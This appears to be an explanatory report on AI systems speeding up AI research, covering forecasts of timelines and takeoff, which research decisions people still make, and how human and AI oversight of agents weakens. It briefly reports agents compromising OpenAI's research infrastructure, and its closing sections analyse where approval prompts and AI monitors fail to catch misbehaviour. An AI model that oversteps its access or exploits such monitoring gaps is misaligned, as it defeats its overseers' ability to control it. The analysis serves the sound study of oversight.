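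The other part was a lower estimate of how useful AI would be on the way to full coding automation. In the old model, an AI halfway to the superhuman coder, measured in factors of ten of effective compute, provided half of the final speedup on a logarithmic scale, so if the final speedup were fourfold, the speedup at the halfway point would be twofold. In the new model, most of the gain comes later, as in METR's simple model. About half of this difference came from a bug in the old model, and the rest from an interpolation method that the group later judged too optimistic.

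### From time horizons to coding uplift

By April 2026 the group was moving its forecasts earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The reasons had more to do with coding agents than with the loop. Both forecasters now thought time horizons were doubling faster, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

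The group also compared its scenario with events. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff that spans 2027 in the scenario would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in chips and staff. By July, progress was closer to 75% of the scenario's pace. AI's contribution to research was much further behind than the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was contributing when the scenario began.

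A basic weakness of forecasts based on time horizons is that nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other methods in August. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift.

#### The uplift method step by step

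An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the part to extrapolate is uplift minus 1. The method assumes that this quantity grows exponentially. If the uplift is $U_0$ today and the excess over 1 doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$U(t) = 1 + (U_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}$$

and it reaches a target $U^*$ after

$$t^* = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U^*-1}{U_0-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes $\log_2 19$, or about 4.25 doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028. The uplift would be 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after fifteen and 17 after twenty.

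The starting value is a compromise between sources that disagree widely. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from METR's later trial, as something like a lower bound, and also considered the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff survey and a private estimate of 1.7 from Ryan Greenblatt for research labour as a whole. The table shows when uplift would reach 20 with other starting values and doubling times, counting from mid-August 2026:

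| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | March 2029 | Spring 2030 | July 2032 |
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 | January 2031 |
| 2 | November 2027 | **May 2028** | June 2029 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | May 2028 |

The dates run from May 2027 to July 2032, although every cell uses the same formula and target. Halving the excess uplift always adds exactly one doubling time, so errors matter most when the uplift is close to 1. Lowering the uplift from 1.2 to 1.04, a difference of 16 percentage points, delays the date by about a year. The target matters less, since raising it from 20 to 32, the full AI Futures Model's median at the Automated Coder milestone, would add only three and a half months.

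The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the reported gain rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, which would mean a doubling every two months. But Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Lifland and colleagues corrected for this by dating the model to when the trend would have reached its level, and got about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

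If staff exaggerated the excess by the same factor in both surveys, the doubling time is still right. But Kokotajlo put the real uplift at 2 when staff reported 4 in the later survey. If their earlier answer of 1.25 was accurate, the excess had grown only fourfold, and with the same correction each doubling took about six months. The surveys also asked about people's overall output, which is closer to researcher uplift than to coding uplift.

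In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more tasks and speeds up research. The forecasters then adjust the result using their judgement. In August, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070, while Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after April 2030. They were using the same model, so a forecast's median is not very informative without its spread.

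### What happens after coding is automated

A stronger loop brings full coding automation closer. It also affects how fast AI improves afterwards, but through research taste, the skill of learning more from each experiment. In the AI Futures Model, better coding matters less and less once AI does all of it, because the company's chips limit how many experiments it can run. Further acceleration then has to come mainly from better research taste.

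Whether taste alone could sustain an explosion depends on how long each doubling of AI's research speedup takes compared with the doubling before it. The group calls this ratio $b$, and in a simple model it follows from the returns to research effort:

$$b = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

In *AI 2027*, $b$ was about 0.7, so each doubling took 30% less time than the last. In the December 2025 model, $b$ was about 1.2 in the median case, equivalent to an $r$ of about 0.8. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months when $b$ is 0.7 and about 45 months when it is 1.2.

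This exaggerates the difference between the two forecasts, because the newer model also lets the company's compute grow. The inputs are also very uncertain. In 38% of simulations $b$ was below 1, and in 17% takeoff was at least as explosive as in the scenario. The new estimate was lower mainly because the group now expected research taste to improve more slowly, based on how quickly AI had passed through the human range of ability on other tasks.

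That estimate has since risen a little. In August, Lifland and Halstead took account of preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. It is unclear whether the result would hold for questions without checkable answers, and METR's staff found models weak at those.

#### Adding time for retraining

Another change in August slowed the modelled takeoff. The model had previously left out the time spent waiting for training, which is part of Ord's generation time. Lifland and colleagues now simulate the leading company's training run explicitly, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

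Suppose AI researchers find one better training method a week, and a training run takes thirteen weeks. If each method helped immediately, the researchers would get slightly better every week. But if they have to be retrained to benefit, they work for all thirteen weeks with the same abilities and then receive thirteen improvements at once, so the methods they find early in the run don't help them find later ones. The faster research becomes, the more compounding they lose to this delay.

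The group noticed only recently that it had left retraining out, and its members suspect there may be similar omissions. To allow for this, Halstead makes the period between an Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top experts last at least six months in a quarter of his simulations. He also shortens many of the longest takeoffs, because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and producing chips. Lifland made a similar adjustment in December 2025, raising the probability of reaching superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder from the model's 43% to 60%.

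#### Does an early start mean a fast takeoff?

In the AI Futures Model, it usually does. Among simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had a lower $b$ than the scenario's, compared with 17% of all simulations. AI that greatly speeds up research before full automation will probably also do so afterwards, and the model includes a link between how fast AI learns coding and how fast it learns taste.

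Kokotajlo has doubts about this correlation. If an Automated Coder arrives late, companies will have had years to accumulate chips, and their first methods for building one will probably waste a lot of compute. AI could then improve very quickly by removing the waste. A later arrival might therefore bring a more sudden takeoff, so forecasting the milestone five years later isn't enough reason to expect that people will have more time to respond once it arrives.

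### What changed in November

On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* focuses on a later milestone than the Automated Coder, the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, gave even odds of reaching it before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028.

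METR's report was the biggest single reason. METR reported that the pace of progress had doubled and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. They estimated that this speedup put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

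A speedup of 1.7 isn't directly comparable to the threefold multiplier in the scenario for January 2027. The 1.7 covers all progress, including the part that comes from more chips, and AI has to achieve it after many of the easy ideas have already been found.

They then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
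| Extend Anthropic staff's estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's index of how much research Claude leads | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of an explosion driven only by software | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

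Several of these dates don't depend on further acceleration from AI. The recent pace is so much faster than the earlier one that a straight-line extension reaches the milestone in 2027. The index of Claude-led work is the least reliable of these trends to extend, because its cut-off may exaggerate the recent rise.

The February date has a different weakness. Lifland and colleagues got it by discarding every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate. The remaining simulations were extreme even by Kokotajlo's standards. In a typical one, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If the August model was wrong about something else, such as how quickly coding alone speeds up research, the remaining simulations could match November's speedup for the wrong reason and then accelerate too fast. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the model's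 failure but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required the speedup to have been 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because the simulations that met both conditions were accelerating less steeply.

Cotra's simplest extrapolation is even faster and reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. All of these forecasts depend heavily on METR's 80% figure. If Tadepalli is right that extra compute for experiments explains much of the acceleration, AI's own contribution is closer to 1.3 than to 1.7. In that case, neither the filtered simulations nor the comparison with the scenario would support such early dates.

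### Counting the loop twice

Every trend in AI capability measured in 2026 already reflects some help from AI, so a forecaster who extends the trend and then adds a speedup for that help counts its effect twice.

Suppose time horizons double every four months, and AI's help makes progress 25% faster than people could manage alone. Without AI, horizons would double every five months. A forecaster who mistakes four months for the unaided doubling time and divides it by 1.25 would get 3.2 months. An AI that needs eight more doublings would then seem less than 26 months away instead of 32, even if AI's help had not increased.

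The AI Futures Model contained this mistake until Lifland and colleagues removed it in August. For simplicity, they had assumed that progress today was about as fast as it would be if people did all the research. That was reasonable when AI gave little help. As AI helped more, the assumption made the model underestimate how much effective compute had gone into each recent gain in time horizons. This made later gains look too easy in a future where AI speeds up the growth of effective compute.

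The right correction depends on how AI's help will change. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast today and 3.4 times as fast next year, next year's pace should be twice today's, not 3.4 times. A forecaster who extends a trend from before 2025, when AI gave little help, should use the full 3.4 multiplier.

A subtler problem is that an extrapolation of exponential coding uplift may already include some acceleration from the loop, since uplift can grow exponentially partly because better AI helps build the next AI. Someone who uses the simple formula and then subtracts a few months "for automation" could therefore count that acceleration twice. Halstead and his colleagues handle this in the full model by using the current doubling time only to set its starting conditions.

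Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. In August, Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because forecasts from time horizons, revenue and uplift gave nearly the same date. But the same person had chosen the inputs for all three forecasts, and all three measures rise when a company releases a better coding model. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The methods in the November table also overlap, because several use figures from Anthropic and two rely on its staff's reports of their own uplift.

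### Why forecasters still disagree

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people reacted too strongly to METR's report. One argument is that it would be absurd for AI to make each researcher seven times as fast, a figure Tadepalli had earlier used to explain Anthropic's acceleration. People working in parallel duplicate each other's work, so it takes roughly fifty times the staff to match a team in which everyone works seven times as fast. If the speedup were real, Anthropic would therefore rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up frontier AI.

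By the same reasoning, the OpenAI staff who would trade 40% of their team for better agents are reporting a speedup of only about 1.3x per person. Greenblatt's model then gives an overall acceleration of 10–12%. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be slightly higher. The 1.3x figure underestimates AI's total contribution because the OpenAI question compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI at all.

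Google DeepMind's recovery is further evidence against a strong loop. Tadepalli argues that if better internal models were already decisive, a company with weaker ones shouldn't have been able to narrow the gap in public models, as Google did in the autumn of 2026. But Google also has a great deal of compute and could have caught up by using more of it.

Naam is sceptical because of how AI performs in ordinary work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times as long as the ones OpenAI measured internally and 114 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied. These gaps are a serious problem for the scenario's account of long tasks, but they matter less for the November forecasts, most of which extrapolate something else. AI could still speed up research substantially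 by doing many short tasks.

#### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli's broadest objection applies even if AI fully automates AI research in 2027. An AI that excels at improving training code may still need data from medicine, law or engineering before it can outperform experts in those fields, and collecting that data could take years. METR studied the pace of progress at an AI company, so its report provides little evidence about this step from AI research to other fields. In the AI Futures Model the step is just another milestone, which helps explain why an earlier date for automated research so readily leads to an earlier date for superintelligence.

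Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his forecast partly because of METR's report and partly because AI had advanced so quickly in fields where a computer can check the answer. If computers can check much of AI research in the same way, it could advance as quickly as mathematics did.

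In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still thinks it naive to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work, because current models lack basic learning abilities. His forecast therefore depends on automated researchers finding ways to give models those abilities. That is plausible, but success in mathematics is only indirect evidence for it, since researchers may have to test a new learning method in large, expensive training runs.

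Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the estimate that put $r$ at 0.83 for chess programs, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. The two agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that even 20% is high enough to need a serious plan.

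Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, describes the process as "lossy" self-improvement. Models become central to building their successors, but friction reduces the gain from each round. With enough friction, the loop fades, as in the growth models when $r$ is below 1, even if the first few rounds look impressive.

A March 2026 study based on interviews with 25 AI researchers found a similar division. The researchers broadly agreed that AI would take over more of AI development but disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who see better models earlier but also have more incentive to believe in their product.

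The January 2026 workshop report *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that new data may not bring these groups together because people interpret the same evidence through different assumptions about how AI research works. If AI doubles code output without doubling progress, one expert may see the first stage of an explosion, and another may see a lasting bottleneck. METR's report changed more minds than most evidence because it measured the pace of progress. But people could still disagree about how much of that progress was due to AI and whether it would extend from AI research to other fields.

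Forecasters' past accuracy offers limited guidance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that most people had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated it most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The AI Futures Project published a scenario that predicted faster progress than occurred, but its August model was too conservative and nearly ruled out what METR found in November. A wide range of dates is therefore more credible than any of the project's median forecasts.

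#### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Many of the earliest dates are conditional. Until August, the AI Futures Project hadn't said clearly whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and its members had made different assumptions. Since then, it has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as technically feasible. The November dates are likewise conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown.

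Paul Christiano's forecast has a similar condition. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary that, without any slowing down, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if developers went ahead at full speed and still had nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

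These numbers overstate what forecasters expect if they think a slowdown is likely. Someone who gives a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at full speed, and a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, should give 45% overall. Conditional forecasts need this adjustment before they can be compared with ones that already allow for political decisions.

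## Which decisions people still make

The 2027 forecasts assume that AI companies go ahead at full speed, and people still decide whether they do. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that people there still choose what to research, which findings to follow up, and whether to expand, halt or release a system. Agents do more and more of the work between those decisions and make many smaller decisions themselves.

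### From choosing goals to releasing a model

Choosing goals is the work AI has taken over least. Anthropic says its employees get more open-ended tasks as they gain experience. A new engineer might fix a broken export button, a more experienced one might find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what a team should build next quarter. Claude can now take on problems like the first two, but Anthropic still considers it far behind people at choosing goals.

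These choices affect what AI becomes good at. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company could make its models better at mathematics by focusing on it. It has chosen instead to prioritize automating AI research, including alignment research (getting AI to do what people intend).

People and AI share the next stage, proposing experiments. Once Anthropic's staff had chosen a safety problem and written the scoring rules, Claude agents designed every experiment themselves. In academic science, people seem to keep more control over the details. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists exchanged with ChatGPT. Scientists exploring a new direction often asked AI what to investigate, but those developing a specific research question typically supplied the question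 themselves and asked AI to refine or evaluate it. AI can influence a decision even when a person makes the final choice, because a researcher who picks from its suggestions may never think of other options.

Agents do most of the work of running experiments, at least when the task is well defined. They write code, try settings, restart failed jobs and monitor training runs without a person approving each step. People step in when an agent gets stuck or goes in the wrong direction, which still happens in many longer tasks.

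Agents also analyse the results, but people decide which ones to believe, and this can involve a lot of checking. On October 6, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. A mistaken conclusion about a training method could be harder to find, because it may rest on an experiment that few people can afford to repeat.

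The decisions about compute are larger and less frequent. OpenAI's classification of its agents' work puts allocating resources in the same phase as deciding what to work on, and agents do very little high-level planning. They do use compute whenever they launch an experiment, so a researcher who starts ten agents has delegated many small decisions about using compute. People still decide whether to start a large training run, without knowing exactly what it will produce. Pachocki describes such runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.

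People at OpenAI also decide whether to release a model. By then, AI may have written most of the code behind the model and analysed many of its test results, so the people deciding may rely heavily on AI for what they know about it.

### Three meanings of "human in the loop"

Companies often promise to keep a human in the loop, which can mean that people do some of the work, choose its direction, or have the power to stop it. A company can keep one of these roles and lose another. Anthropic's engineers now type little of the company's code, but they still choose what Claude should build. A safety official may have the authority to halt a training run but no influence on the direction of the work.

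More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, on average, according to The Rundown AI's account of OpenAI's November report. The agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. A researcher who spent all eight hours directing them could give each hour of agent work about ten and a half minutes, compared with about 19 minutes at August's figure of 3.1 workdays.

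Researchers also read, plan and talk to colleagues, so the real figure must be lower. That may not be a problem if an agent is watching a training run and nothing goes wrong. But a researcher with ten minutes to review an hour of an agent's work can mostly check the result, and has little time to question the choices behind it.

OpenAI was able to stop some training that summer, but only after it noticed a problem. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while other research continued.

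A second restriction shows that stopping one project may not slow a company down much. On August 7, early evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI limited where its staff could run it. In the following week, Astra-class models used 59% fewer chips in the reinforcement-learning work that the company analysed, while other models used 17% more, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

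### Does human judgement limit the pace?

If people keep making the important decisions, the speed of their judgement could eventually limit overall progress. AI can write code a hundred times faster, but a research director can't choose which project to fund that much faster. By Amdahl's law, the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole process can get.

The opposing view is that each decision now directs far more work. A researcher who once spent a week carrying out one idea can hand it to an agent and move on to the next. Anthropic argues that this would make progress compound even if Claude never acquired research taste. People would spend most of their time setting directions, a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest.

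Suppose that a project used to take a researcher 40 hours, with 4 hours of decisions and 36 hours of carrying them out. Each new generation of AI halves the human time needed for carrying them out, but the decisions still take 4 hours:

| AI generation | Hours of decisions | Hours of other human work | Projects per 40-hour week | Gain over previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 36 | 1.0 | |
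| First | 4 | 18 | 1.8 | 82% |
| Second | 4 | 9 | 3.1 | 69% |
| Third | 4 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 53% |
| Fourth | 4 | 2.3 | 6.4 | 36% |
| Fifth | 4 | 1.1 | 7.8 | 22% |

Both sides could cite this table. By the fifth generation, the researcher's decisions direct almost eight times as much work a week, even though AI makes none of those decisions. But the gains are shrinking, and the researcher can't get past ten projects a week, however many generations follow. A company that had seen only the first two generations would have little evidence of this limit.

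The ceiling could still rise if AI helped people decide faster without making the decisions for them, for example by summarising the results and comparing the options. If each generation also cut decision time by 20%, output growth would eventually settle at 25% per generation, with no ceiling.

A decision could also direct a larger project. After a person spends the same 4 hours thinking, agents might test fifty versions of an idea instead of one. If doubling the work behind each decision makes the result 1.4 times as valuable, then after ten doublings the same number of decisions produces about 29 times as much value. Progress would compound without the AI having any research taste, but it would also take about a thousand times as much work, which has to run on the company's chips.

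The disagreement therefore depends on how well extra work can replace good judgement. Suppose only one of ten ideas is good. On average, a researcher with excellent taste finds it on the second try, while someone who picks at random needs 5.5 tries. If each test takes an hour on a few chips, agents can test all ten overnight and the researcher's taste hardly matters. But if each test occupies the company's largest group of chips for a month, the researcher finds the good idea three and a half months sooner. Taste also matters when no test can show which idea was best.

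Anthropic thinks most progress in AI is closer to the case where trying again is inexpensive. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude is good at. But some problems appear only in very large models, where another try can be expensive.

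The available evidence favours the leverage view for now. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and people were still choosing the company's research directions. Even if AI caused only part of that acceleration, relying on human judgement had not prevented it. But a doubling is far below the tenfold ceiling in the example, so it is weak evidence about what happens later.

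OpenAI's experiment count may be an early sign of a limit. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) points out that the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off, while researchers' use of coding tools had grown by about 900% since July. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusions, because a similar company should have had a similar boost from AI. However, experiments may have become larger or better planned, which would make the count a poor measure of research. A shortage of chips, rather than of good decisions, may also have limited the number of experiments.

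Scientists in other fields describe a similar backlog. *AI in Science* surveyed more than 600 of them and found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they used for more research. They also reported a growing number of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI's output. Better judgement would help them choose which hypotheses to test, but more laboratory capacity would also reduce the backlog. Similarly, AI companies would probably benefit from both better judgement and more chips.

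### What each view predicts

Anthropic describes three possible futures, which differ in how much people still contribute. In the first, the trend stalls. More data and compute might not produce good research judgement, or the world might not be able to make chips and electricity fast enough. Today's AI would still spread through the economy, and a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000.

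In the second future, where the alternating loop is strongest, AI does a large part of AI development while people set directions and judge results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The third future is full recursive self-improvement, in which compute and the discovery of more efficient methods determine the pace. People mostly oversee and verify the work of what is effectively a laboratory run by AI.

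By Amdahl's law, the hundredfold gain in Anthropic's second future requires people's share of the original work to fall to 1%, and the thousandfold gain requires 0.1%. If setting directions takes a single-digit percentage of the work, the gain is capped at between about 11 and 100 times. A hundredfold gain is then barely possible, and a thousandfold gain is out of reach unless decisions get faster or each one directs a larger project.

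If judgement is the limit, the second future should level off. Staff would spend nearly all their time on decisions, ideas would pile up, and each new model would add less to the company's output than the last. Ideas are already piling up at Anthropic, but there is little public evidence that new models are adding less. On the leverage view, each hour of human decisions should keep producing more, even after people have handed over almost all other work.

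The third future requires AI with good enough research taste that it no longer needs people's. Writing more code and running more experiments would not be enough if people still had to tell the agents what was worth trying. Early tests of research taste are a reason to take this future seriously, but most measured choices that someone could check soon afterward.

Anthropic thinks the evidence points towards the second future and that the first is unlikely, because none of the abilities it can measure has stopped improving at the usual rate. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because in the example above the researcher's output approaches a ceiling even though AI halves the remaining work in every generation without slowing down.

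### Designing AI to work with researchers

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, a position paper from Meta's AI research group, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose keeping people involved by building AI specifically to do research with them. They call this *co-improvement* and contrast it with self-improvement, which aims to remove people from the loop as soon as possible.

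Weston and Foerster propose treating collaboration between people and AI as a skill that developers can train. AI improved quickly at coding because companies built tests and training data for it. They want similar tests and training data for finding research problems, designing experiments, analysing errors and the other stages of research, with people and AI sharing each stage. A company would measure whether a person and an AI did better research together, rather than how many papers the AI could produce alone.

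The paper argues that co-improvement would be faster than self-improvement, because people and AI are currently good at different things, and safer, because people could steer at every step. The claim about speed is plausible while AI still has weak research taste. If a person can tell the AI which of ten expensive experiments to run, the pair should make faster progress than the AI alone. But the paper includes no experiment comparing the two approaches, and it predicts that AI will eventually surpass people at every measured task. It is unclear how people would speed up research after that.

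Training an AI to be a good research partner may also bring that point closer. Each time a researcher corrects a bad experimental plan, the company gains an example it could use to train an AI that needs no correction. Weston and Foerster expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. They hope people will guide its development and become more capable along the way.

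#### The pressure to remove people

Competition is a more immediate problem, because the faster AI makes the rest of the work, the more a company falls behind by waiting for people. Suppose a company spends a week in each round waiting for people to judge results and choose the next step. If everything else takes 26 weeks, skipping that week saves less than 4% of the time. If AI cuts everything else to three weeks, a rival that skips the week completes about 17 rounds a year instead of 13.

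OpenAI is already under some of this pressure. Pachocki writes that the company focuses on recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier of AI research. He also describes the central challenge as automating research while keeping people involved. The two aims are compatible as long as people improve the research more than they delay it. Once they don't, a company that keeps them involved has to accept slower progress or hope that its rivals do the same.

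Until then, a company that removes people too early could fall behind. A week of human thought saves time if it prevents a useless three-month training run. Human involvement can also be worthwhile for safety, even when it slows research. OpenAI, for example, accepted some delay with its summer pause without waiting for everyone else.

But one company can't do this indefinitely if its rivals pull ahead. Anthropic says a pause by a single company would change who leads without giving society much more time to prepare. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns become common until developers share safety requirements, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. A requirement to keep people in charge of certain decisions could be shared and enforced in the same way, so that no company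 would gain by being the first to drop it.

#### What happened in chess

Chess is a small example of people and machines working as partners. Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and the next year he played a match in which both players could consult a computer, much as Vinge had suggested. In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also had computer help. The amateurs were unusually good at deciding which positions to examine more closely and which program to trust, skills that resemble research taste.

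Human-machine chess teams lost their advantage over machines playing alone as chess programs improved. People found fewer mistakes to correct, and overruling the program became more likely to make a move worse than better. If AI research went the same way, co-improvement could be the fastest approach only for a while, even if the human partners didn't get any worse.

The comparison with chess fits some parts of AI research much better than others. A chess program has fixed rules and an undisputed goal, and it can play millions of games to find out what works. Speeding up training code is similar. Deciding what a new model should be able to do, or whether it is safe enough to release, is different because people disagree about what would count as success. People also kept a place in chess after machines overtook them. Tournament organisers ban computer help during games, and the ban works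 because it applies to every player.

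## How human oversight weakens and what could preserve it

A company can leave every important decision to people and still lose control of its research if those people no longer know enough to decide well. Chan and colleagues argue that automating AI research makes this more likely, because people who do less of the work have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to recognise and fix them. AI could do some of the oversight instead, but nobody yet knows how to make that reliable, and recent AI systems have been harder to oversee than earlier ones.

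### More work than people can check

If Anthropic's reviewers spent the same number of hours on eight times the 2024 volume of code, they could give each line only an eighth as much attention. Anthropic now has Claude check proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are added to the codebase. When the company tested this on old changes, it found that Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site.

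Anthropic's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third of them is an improvement. But a company that wanted to replace its human reviewers would also need to know how often Claude finds the bugs that people do catch. People had written the code, and Claude may be worse at checking its own, because a model that misunderstands a system when writing code for it may misunderstand it in the same way when reviewing that code. And if bugs grow in proportion to code, eight times as much code would still have more than five times as many bugs after Claude caught a third of them.

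Asking people to approve an agent's actions one by one works even less well. *Approval is not oversight*, a blog post by the software company Unless, reports figures that Anthropic released when it made an automated check the default in its coding tool. Users approved 97% of the requests they saw. In a trial, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automated check stopped 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked six that the check would have allowed.

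*Unless* describes the trial as having 1,053 paid testers, but the percentages and counts fit together if there were about 1,053 dangerous commands. In that case, the automated check caught about 937 of them and people caught 143. Using both would have caught about 943, raising the success rate from the automated check's 89% to 89.6%. About 110 would still have got through.

Paid testers may be less careful than engineers working on their own company's systems, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that its new default was safe. Still, the gap is too large for these factors to explain easily. Unless concludes that people should set limits in advance and have software enforce them. People could then use their judgement when they have time to think, though they would have to anticipate which limits are needed.

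### Monitoring by AI

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most used internal platform, according to 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. No human staff could monitor that many agents, so AI does most of the monitoring. Anthropic reported that its monitoring covered over a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. The monitoring also flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to people.

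A rate of one block per 47,000 decisions may be reassuring, but it depends on both how often agents misbehave and how often the monitors notice. At that rate, a billion decisions would produce about 21,000 blocks. If every block was justified, agents could have made about 24,000 harmful decisions with the monitors catching 90% of them, or about 210,000 with the monitors catching 10%.

The 50 transcripts raise a similar problem. If one in a thousand flagged transcripts contained something serious, that would be 100 serious transcripts a week, twice as many as people read. Perhaps the system picks the right 50, but Anthropic hasn't published the evidence needed to check.

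박정환 says outsiders would need to know the monitors' detection rate on known misbehaviour and have an independent team attack the system. Such tests are feasible but limited. If testers planted 300 examples of bad behaviour and the monitors caught every one, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, and far higher for kinds of misbehaviour the testers hadn't thought of.

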